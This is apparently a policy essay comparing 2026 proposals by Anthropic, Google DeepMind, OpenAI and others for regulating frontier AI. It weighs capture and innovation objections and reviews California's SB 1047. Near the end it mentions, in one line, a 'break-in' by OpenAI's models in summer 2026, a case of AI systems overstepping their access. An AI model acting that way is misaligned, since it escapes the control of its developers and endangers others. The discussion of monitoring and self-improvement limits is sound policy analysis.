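Anthropic suggests another safeguard that would weaken the agency considerably. The agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Suppose government scientists conclude that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, but the developer and its evaluator both disagree. If the evaluator was qualified and had enough time and access, the agency could do nothing. The rule would stop an official from inventing a danger to punish a company the president dislikes. But it would also make the choice of evaluator decisive, and in the basic version the developer makes that choice.

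Anthropic acknowledges that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Public money or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators, so that none depended on a single developer. Ideally, Anthropic writes, a government agency would be able to do the evaluations itself.

Axios described Amodei as wanting an agency that could block releases from its first day. Anthropic is more tentative in the framework, where it presents the blocking power as a set of options and suggests that policymakers could start with something lighter and tighten it as models improve. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* described a confidential draft of a more specific proposal, which Politico had obtained. The draft would let the government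 block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the figures in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic's principles of November 2026

In June Amodei wrote that AI might one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but that legislators shouldn't get ahead of the evidence. By 30 November he was asking for several stricter rules. The most important change would let the government block the training of a frontier model or its use inside the company, as well as its release. Stanton quotes his condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process", so that they aren't secretive or arbitrary.

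The power to block training is one of five principles. The other four would give the government earlier warning or slow the developers down.

Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. They could share sensitive details with regulators or evaluators instead of publishing them. These rules would cover much of the period before release, when the state laws require little.

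Every frontier developer would also have to let in embedded evaluators, outside examiners with roughly the access of an employee. Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs employee, compares them in the newsletter post *AI* to the government examiners who work on site at large banks. An examiner who works in the building can check whether staff follow the safety procedures on an ordinary day and ask about a test that the company's report left out, while one who only reads the report sees what the company chose to write down.

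Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. One way to impose it would be a waiting period before a significantly more capable model could help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, though Amodei did not propose that number for the law.

A fixed wait would matter more as research got faster. If a company needs 90 days to produce each new generation of models, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 16%, to 104 days. If automated research cut the 90 days to 10, the same wait would more than double the cycle, to 24 days. The real slowdown would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. The rule would also need to define "significantly" more capable, or a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in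 many small steps.

The last principle concerns the pace of the whole industry. In September Amodei had suggested two ways to slow it. The government could cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could block any model that reached a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, before its developer had matching safeguards and security. He now prefers capability thresholds, applied by a qualified agency. Parekh explains that a cap on computing slows everyone equally, whereas thresholds let developers with good enough safeguards keep going, which gives companies a reason to make their models safer.

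The drawback of a capability threshold is that danger is much harder to measure than computing power. An inspector can estimate a training run's FLOPs from the number of chips and how long they ran. To apply a capability threshold, the agency needs one test of what a model can do and another of whether its safeguards work. If either test is poor, the agency could let a dangerous model through or hold back a safe one.

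Parekh thinks the power to block training and the capability thresholds would together come close to requiring a licence to train. The agency could stop a company from building a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent. That is the top rung of the ladder, and none of the four existing laws goes that far. In the same essay, Amodei still rejects a general halt or pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

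### Anthropic on state law and lawsuits

Amodei does not ask for a single national rule to fully replace the state laws, or for full protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. A company that wanted a federal law mainly for its own convenience would probably ask for both in return.

In June Anthropic opposed pre-empting state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Even then, it wanted Congress to override the states only on the specific functions the federal government had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. In November Amodei favoured leaving more power to the states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that a federal law should be "primarily" a minimum, which states could exceed "in most areas". This wording leaves room for some pre-emption, and Amodei's critics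 may want to know which areas he would exclude. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low but strongly agrees with Amodei on pre-emption and liability.

Amodei argues that following the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that lawsuits alone are not enough to ensure safety. This fits Shavell's argument for using both regulation and liability. But Amodei supports liability only for companies that fail to take reasonable care, a looser standard than the nuclear-style liability Trout recommends. Reasonable care is already the usual standard, so his proposal would preserve the threat of lawsuits without strengthening it.

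### Google DeepMind's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away. He proposes that the United States set up a standards body before it arrives. Developers would pay for the body, which would examine frontier models before release, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

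The body would gain its power in stages. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* explains that it would develop tests for frontier models, which would be voluntary at first and mandatory later. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that companies could eventually have to pass these tests to sell their models, and that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

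Starting with voluntary tests is practical because nobody yet has a settled way to test for loss of control, and an industry body could revise a bad test faster than Congress could amend a law. The risk is that the tests never become compulsory. Until they do, a company that dislikes its result can release the model anyway, as is roughly the case under the government's existing voluntary testing agreements.

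The comparison with FINRA also depends on a law that has no equivalent for AI. That law requires most American brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker can't escape its rules by giving up membership. Without a similar law, an AI standards body would have authority only over the companies that chose to join.

On 15 September The Straits Times (2026) reported, in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body similar to FINRA. Two weeks later, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, described this as a change of direction, because the companies had first wanted federal oversight and were now reportedly planning their own authority.

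Such a body could still help by agreeing on tests that a later law would make compulsory, and the federal government could take over its supervision. But it could also give Congress an excuse to do nothing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written in July, argues that the effectiveness of a FINRA-style regulator will depend on design choices that people are making now. Compulsory membership is probably the most important choice, since Amodei himself warns that a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

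### OpenAI's several plans

OpenAI has published more proposals than its competitors, and they are harder to combine into one system. Its June 2026 governance plan included an outside evaluator, but the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the evaluator could not block a release. The institute also found that most of what the plan needed did not exist yet, including definitions of the thresholds and organisations able to do the assessments, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

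In the *Financial Times*, Altman described his international forum as a US-led body that would certify countries and companies as well as safety standards. A country or company that refused to comply could lose the right to buy the best AI or to sell its own. The IAEA has no comparable leverage of its own. The threat would work best against countries that depend on American AI and worst against those able to build their own frontier models.

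In September OpenAI returned to the international theme in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The paper proposes complementary national and international standards, common measurements, and shared procedures for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. Altman also urged countries to adopt shared standards when he spoke to the UN Security Council that month.

OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, is about how capable AI should be allowed to become. In it, Altman and Brockman set out two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in a work of the same title. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

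To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or part of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, then over *N* predictions:

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)*

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and tends to fall as models become generally more capable, which is why OpenAI calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ.

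Perplexity is a poor measure of danger because later training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity. It is also an awkward way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting text than even small language models of the time, which were far less capable than people at most other things. A limit based on perplexity would therefore need to be combined with other tests. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this for the first threshold, which they say should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

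According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the statement contains no number for the first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty. Parekh adds that it gives the government no role. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say which institution would decide or how. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little unfair, because a duty to prove that safeguards work would be a serious limit if someone independent judged the proof. But under the statement as written, the developers could judge it themselves, which makes the limits a voluntary commitment.

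In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. OpenAI now describes the danger as much closer, but neither its June plan nor its November principles would let an American official stop a model. The company may intend the principles to work alongside a licensing agency or the international forum.

### Microsoft and Meta

In May 2023, Microsoft's paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* proposed a new government regulator to license highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Developers would have to notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the risks, and let internal and external experts test the model before release. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly praised Hassabis's plan in July 2026, according to Axios. That plan, for an industry-funded body that starts with voluntary tests, is a much smaller request than government licensing,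 though supporting it is compatible with wanting licensing later.

Meta has been the most reluctant of the large American developers. When it refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Axios reported in July 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was working on a memo of his own. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' statement that month, but the statement did not call for a domestic regulator.

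### The plans compared

| Plan | Who is covered | Who sets and checks the standards | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Developers write their own frameworks; independent evaluators review the risks; an agency enforces | The agency or a court could block release |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Frontier developers | A government agency or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | The government could block training, internal use or release |
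| Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Developers of frontier models | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Nothing binding at first; later, loss of access to the market |
| OpenAI, forum of summer 2026 | Countries and companies | A US-led international forum | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | Every frontier developer | Developers agree on limits; no checker named | No enforcer named |
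| Microsoft, May 2023 | Highly capable models and their data centres | A government regulator, with internal and external testers | Refusal of a licence |

Anthropic comes closest to meeting the demands that the coalition of safety and consumer groups sent to the Senate in September. Its November principles include compulsory testing, examiners inside every frontier developer, and an agency to apply the capability thresholds. But Amodei has not said what test result should stop a model, and under the June framework each developer would still write its own safety rules, which the coalition wants the government to write. His exceptions to the pre-emption of state law also fall short of the coalition's demand.

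Google DeepMind and OpenAI are further from the coalition's position. Hassabis would let an industry-funded body develop the tests and would make them voluntary at first. OpenAI's evaluator could examine a model but not stop it, and the company's November principles don't require an independent examination at all. Axios reported that all three chief executives wanted the federal government, rather than individual states, to set the terms. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's defence of state laws, but it suggests the other two companies would resist the coalition on this point.

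Some of the proposals go well beyond existing law. Illinois will require an auditor to check whether a company followed its own framework, while Anthropic's evaluator would also have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptably low. Anthropic would make fines grow with a company's worldwide revenue, whereas the American states set fixed caps. It would also require companies to report any theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt. The June framework keeps California's rule that a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the November duty to disclose serious incidents would need a broader definition to cover a harmless break-in.

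No American statute provides for embedded evaluators, a waiting period or a power to block release on safety grounds. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model, but it can't forbid training. Still, a company in California already has legal duties, which is more than it would have during the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan or under OpenAI's November principles.

Anthropic's requests also resemble bills that American legislators have tended to reject. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while the bills that became law were more modest and mirrored what the companies already did. For example, New York dropped the RAISE Act's release ban, which would have worked through the courts, much like one of Anthropic's options for blocking a release.

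## The objection that the request is regulatory capture

Critics on the right and the left accuse the frontier developers of attempting regulatory capture, which means turning regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Some think the companies want rules too burdensome for smaller competitors to cope with, which Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call entry-barrier capture. Others think the companies want rules so weak that they can carry on much as before, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

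A government worried about entry-barrier capture would loosen or drop the rules, while one worried about corrosive capture would tighten them. Both accusations draw on theories economists developed in the 1970s and 1980s to explain why a company might want government regulation.

### Why a company might want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the regulation operates "primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but the idea is now associated with him.

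Stigler's argument starts from the government's power to compel people, which no company has. An industry with political influence could ask for a cash subsidy, but that would attract new firms, and the existing ones would have to share the money with them. A rule that keeps new firms out avoids this problem. His example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners if they had not had to share it with new refineries. Airlines had also benefited from entry controls. When he wrote, their regulator had not let any new major carrier start up since 1938.

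Voters put up with such rules because finding out about them isn't worth the trouble. The oil quota cost each American roughly $25 a year, while the refiners had billions at stake. People also can't vote on oil quotas separately. They choose a representative who takes positions on hundreds of issues, and an industry can reward that representative with votes and campaign money.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, where railway journeys were longer (so trucks competed less with trains), and where roads were better. For four-wheeled trucks, these three factors accounted for half of the variation between states. But a state that cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on stronger roads, so the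 pattern is only partial evidence that interest groups determined the limits. His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering, gave weaker results, which he called "not robust".

Stigler's theory fits AI less well than it fits oil quotas because the public already cares about AI. His argument probably applies best to the details of regulation, such as who chooses a developer's evaluator, because few voters will follow disputes about them.

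Stigler argued that politicians usually favour small firms more than an unregulated market would, so big companies don't get everything they want. Under the oil quota, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. An exemption for small AI companies therefore fits his theory, though it also reduces what the large ones could gain.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman went on to explain why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, imagine a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. A new rule raises everyone's costs. The small firms produce less, the price goes up, and the dominant firm comes out ahead if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, their model implies:

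*price rise = r ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s))*

Here *r* is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, and *m* is the dominant firm's share of the market. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy *d*% less and the small firms offer *s*% more. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, *d* is 1 and *s* is 2. A rule that adds $10 to the small firms' cost of producing one more unit then raises the price by $5. The dominant firm profits as long as the rule costs it less than $5 a unit.

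Anthropic can't answer this objection just by pointing out that its proposals would burden Anthropic. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard can shut out competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing, for example when that firm already meets the standard.

The strategy fails if customers can easily switch to another supplier. If a rule raised American start-ups' prices but customers could switch to a foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, Anthropic could not raise its own prices much. The formula also covers only costs that grow with output. A yearly audit costs about the same however much a company sells, so it wouldn't make a small competitor raise its prices. It could still drive that competitor out of business or deter a new one from starting.

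Bruce Yandle, an economist who ran the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, explained how rules like these win public support. When he began reviewing federal regulations in 1976, he expected to teach regulators some economics, but he met industry representatives who feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he compared them to the bootleggers who sold illegal alcohol in states that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the closing laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their competitors for the day.

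The two groups agree on a rule but want different things from it, so its details show whom it serves. In a second article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle observed that bootleggers want a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, but not on drinking. His best example is a 1977 American law that made every new coal-fired power plant install expensive scrubbers to remove pollution from its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Environmental groups and producers of dirty coal both celebrated, the producers because power plants now had less reason to buy clean coal. Yandle's warning signs include rules that require a particular technology or are stricter for newcomers than for existing firms. An AI law would show both signs if it required the testing method that one developer already used and exempted every model already on sale.

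A rule can be good even if it enriches a company it regulates, because the company's profit doesn't determine whether the rule is needed. In the early 1990s, restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser said it had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose sharply and its earnings for one quarter rose 81%, to $86.6 million.

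### Rules too heavy for competitors

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's theory to AI in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software. He thought the bootleggers usually get what they want from such alliances, while the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. Andreessen has his own stake, since his firm invests in start-ups that heavy rules might hold back, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it.

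David Sacks, another investor and formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has made the accusation most persistently. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). By March 2026 he accepted that the company's motives might be ideological, but he still called the result capture. He argued that requiring federal permission to release a model would create "moats" that keep new companies out. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group that reported his remarks, shares his view of Anthropic.

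Sacks made his economic argument in reply to Amodei's essay of 30 November. VandeHei and Allen quote him as calling the proposed duties "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and he argued that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic, which by August 2026 was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, would pay about 0.03% of that. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay 40%. Costs could also rise with the number of models, because a company that builds a hundred specialised models might need a hundred tests, while a company with one family of models can spread the cost of a test over all its sales.

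However, the start-up in this example would have no obligations under Anthropic's June framework, which exempts small companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, describes an August post in which Amodei made this point and said that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. According to a copy of the post in the newsletter The Code, he added that Anthropic had objected to the lower cutoff in California's vetoed SB 1047. A company trying to burden its smaller competitors would have welcomed a lower cutoff, although this is Amodei's own account of what Anthropic did.

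Sacks's argument therefore works only if the rules spread to smaller companies or catch them as they grow, which could happen. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If a legislature acted on this worry, it would impose costs on the companies Sacks wants to protect. Judging how well the thresholds would protect challengers requires evidence about compliance costs and lobbying.

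Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, replies that regulation and competition can coexist. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they must follow rules on food safety and labour. He accepts that large chains comply more easily and have more political influence, but thinks the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison shows that fixed costs don't always produce a monopoly. It is less helpful for predicting what would happen in AI, where computing costs already limit the frontier to a few companies.

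### Rules too light for the developers

The fear of corrosive capture is also old. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal commission that regulated the railways. Olney explained that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to see things increasingly from the railways' point of view. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter shows what one lawyer hoped for, not what the commission went on to do.

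David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, fears something similar from Amodei's plans. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a reply to Amodei's September essay, he accepts that Amodei is sincere. But he thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions come first and Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they hinder the company. He objects mainly to letting the industry shape its own supervision.

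Karpf focuses on Anthropic's offer to host embedded evaluators. He objects to the comparison with bank supervisors, who are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud Andersen failed to stop.

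Part of this objection is out of date. Amodei's November principles would make embedded evaluators compulsory, so a company could no longer withdraw their access when it liked. Karpf also overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, since Anthropic's June framework already included a government agency that could fine developers. Karpf's question about pay is still a good one, because even an evaluator whose access is guaranteed by law may not want to annoy a company they hope will hire them. Paying evaluators from public funds would help, as would banning them from joining the company for some years afterwards.

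Karpf accuses Amodei of entry-barrier capture too. He writes that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage over competitors, such as requiring them to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Sacks has also raised a worry about corrosive capture. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him as saying that the evaluator METR is not independent because it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If he is right about METR, one solution would be to use government examiners, but Sacks opposes creating an agency to regulate AI.

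The broadest study of capture in AI is *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation. With the help of earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil, the team drew up a list of 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation, in five categories:

- Direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations.
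- Conflicting involvement, such as officials taking jobs in the industry.
- Market influence, such as a group of companies setting standards without outsiders.
- Evasion of the law, such as ignoring it or misinterpreting it.
- Influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or exaggerating what a technology can do.

The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a set the experts had collected and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article separately and then resolved their disagreements. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. Influence over debate and evasion of the law were the most common categories. In 49 articles, they also found an argument that served to justify capture, most often that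 regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

Those arguments are all reasons for less regulation, so the study fits corrosive capture better than entry-barrier capture. But the counts don't measure how often capture happens. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure its extent or test whether any mechanism changed a rule. The results also depend heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but 3% of those from Reuters. Before discussing an article, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of 100 cases and shared none in 35.

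The definition is also so broad that a company that breaks copyright law counts as using a capture mechanism even if no regulator favours it. The sample ends more than a year before the developers made their 2026 requests, so it is evidence about the industry's habits and not about those requests.

### Telling the two apart

The two accusations imply different behaviour, which an outsider can look for.

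| | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| What the company gains | Fewer competitors and higher prices | Freedom to take risks that a stricter rule would forbid |
| What it would push for | Expensive tests for every developer; licences that are hard to get | Evaluators that it chooses; voluntary standards |
| What it would resist | Exemptions for small firms and open-weight models | Government examiners; fines that grow with revenue |
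| Remedy | Exempt small firms, simplify the rule or repeal it | Strengthen the rule or replace the regulator |

Some rules could be examples of both. Suppose every developer had to buy a $20 million audit from a firm that never failed anyone. Start-ups would struggle to pay, and the largest companies would carry on as before. Repealing the rule would help the start-ups but leave nobody checking the largest companies. A better change would be to exempt small developers whose models posed little danger and have a public authority choose the auditors.

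In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their 2014 book, Moss and Carpenter argue that US regulators probably now face more pressure to weaken rules than to build barriers to entry. One reason is that modern safety and environmental rules cover many industries at once, so a single industry has less chance to use them for its own advantage. A law for a handful of AI developers would be closer to the older, single-industry regulation that worried Stigler.

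### When capture defeats the case for a rule

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too easily. Almost every rule helps somebody, so a critic who looks for a winner will always find one. Stigler had encouraged this by arguing that the true purpose of a law should be deduced from its effects. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things instead:

1. An account of what the public interest requires, specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong.
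2. Evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

American radio history shows why they are strict. In 1927 federal regulators refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and scholars later assumed that the existing stations had arranged this to keep out competitors. One of the book's chapters found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and reception clear.

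Intent is part of the definition of capture under this test, so Sacks can't call a rule capture "regardless" of Anthropic's motives. But a rule that shuts out good competitors by accident is still a bad rule, even if it isn't capture, and Congress should want to know about it.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* objects that Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is so demanding that probably no case passes it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss say the proof of intent is incomplete even for their closest candidate, the airline regulator that kept out new carriers for decades. They accept that their test will miss some real cases, but believe that false accusations are now the more common error. Legislators writing a new law can't wait for that much proof, because they have to judge the risk of capture before there is any rule to examine. For them, a plausible risk is reason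 enough to add protections.

Carpenter and Moss's other argument is more useful to a legislator. They distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less valuable, from strong capture, which makes it worse than having no rule. In a simplified version of their formula, a captured rule is still worth having if:

*B − K − C > 0*

Here *B* is the rule's benefit, *K* is its ordinary cost and *C* is the damage from capture. Suppose an AI safety law would prevent $10 billion of expected harm and cost $3 billion to follow. If lobbying weakened its tests and reduced the benefit by $4 billion, the law would still be worth $3 billion. If capture did $8 billion of damage, the public would be $1 billion better off without the law. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, but they base this on American agencies that mostly regulate older, slower-moving industries.

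Even strong capture doesn't always justify deregulation. If a company has weakened a safety agency until it is useless, abolishing the agency gives the company what it wanted, and it is better to build a new one. Moss and Carpenter also list ways to prevent capture, including public comment on draft rules, court review, a wide range of independent experts, and officials whose job is to argue against their own agency's view.

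### What evidence would show capture here

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so nobody can have captured one yet. The evidence so far concerns what the companies are asking for and what happened to the state laws.

A developer would probably be using regulation to keep out competitors if it privately lobbied to lower the thresholds at which the rules apply, or to make its own testing method compulsory when other methods worked as well. Internal documents that discussed the effect on competitors would be stronger evidence. After a law took effect, researchers could check whether capable start-ups gave up because of the cost of complying. Anthropic's published proposals count against this accusation, since they exempt small developers and would make fines grow with revenue.

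The published plans give more support to the fear of corrosive capture. Anthropic's limits on its proposed agency, the developers' choice of their own evaluators and Google DeepMind's voluntary first stage would all make oversight easier on the companies, but that doesn't prove the companies intended to weaken it. Anthropic says it wanted to stop officials from abusing their power, and its plan is still stricter than any American law in force. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the plan would probably be weak capture at worst.

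California and New York both dropped audit requirements from their bills before the bills became law. To prove that this was corrosive capture, an investigator would have to show that the audits would have served the public and that developers worked to remove them. The clearest case would be a company that praised audits in public while its lobbyists opposed them.

Legislators could also learn about a company's motives by proposing amendments. A company hoping to keep out competitors would oppose a higher revenue threshold, while one hoping for lenient oversight would oppose letting the government choose its evaluator.

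## The objection that oversight would cost too much innovation

A law can do more harm than good even if no company has captured it. If a frontier model could speed up the search for new medicines, each month that a regulator delays it may lead to deaths, and nobody will be able to identify the victims. People who oppose oversight on these grounds make three independent arguments: officials know too little to write good rules, the law should target harmful uses of AI rather than the models, and heavy regulation would let China overtake America.

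### What regulators can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that no central authority could collect it. A factory manager knows which machine is idle this week, and a shipper knows which vessel is sailing half empty. Prices let such people coordinate without having to explain their reasons. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

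Hayek's argument against central planning also applies to regulation. Amodei argues in his June 2026 essay that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic tradeoffs, so their rules are often both burdensome and ineffective. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, makes a similar argument about AI in its comments to regulators. It warns of "targeting errors", rules that forbid beneficial uses while missing the real harms.

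Waiting until officials know more also makes a technology harder to control. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. Governments now understand far better what cars do to the air and to cities, but they can't easily rebuild the suburbs built around them.

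Amodei used both ideas to explain his early preference for disclosure laws and his mixed feelings about SB 1047, the California bill about which he wrote two public letters. He observed that a company can change its own safety policy when a requirement turns out to be useless, but that a legislature finds it much harder to change a statute.

### What SB 1047 required

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Under the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), it would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had duties at each stage:

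- Before training, secure the model against theft, including by well-resourced hackers, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol.
- Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.
- Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

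The bill also prohibited developers from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or criminal conduct by a model under limited human supervision, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

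Under the bill, developers would not have needed permission to train or release a model, but the attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules and asked a court to order them to stop. The bill therefore provided the fourth rung of the ladder, power to block release, through the courts. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or imminently threatened the public, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

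Its duty to report incidents was also wider than California's current one. It covered any unrequested behaviour by a model that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Under that definition, OpenAI might have had to report the break-in by its models in the summer of 2026.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and objected to how it was targeted. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) thought the bill too narrow because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought it too broad because it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

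Newsom agreed with the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people were already trying to cause the harms in the bill, and that the question was whether large models would make it easier. His point answers the charge that the bill addressed science fiction, but it doesn't show that training cost is a good way to identify dangerous models.

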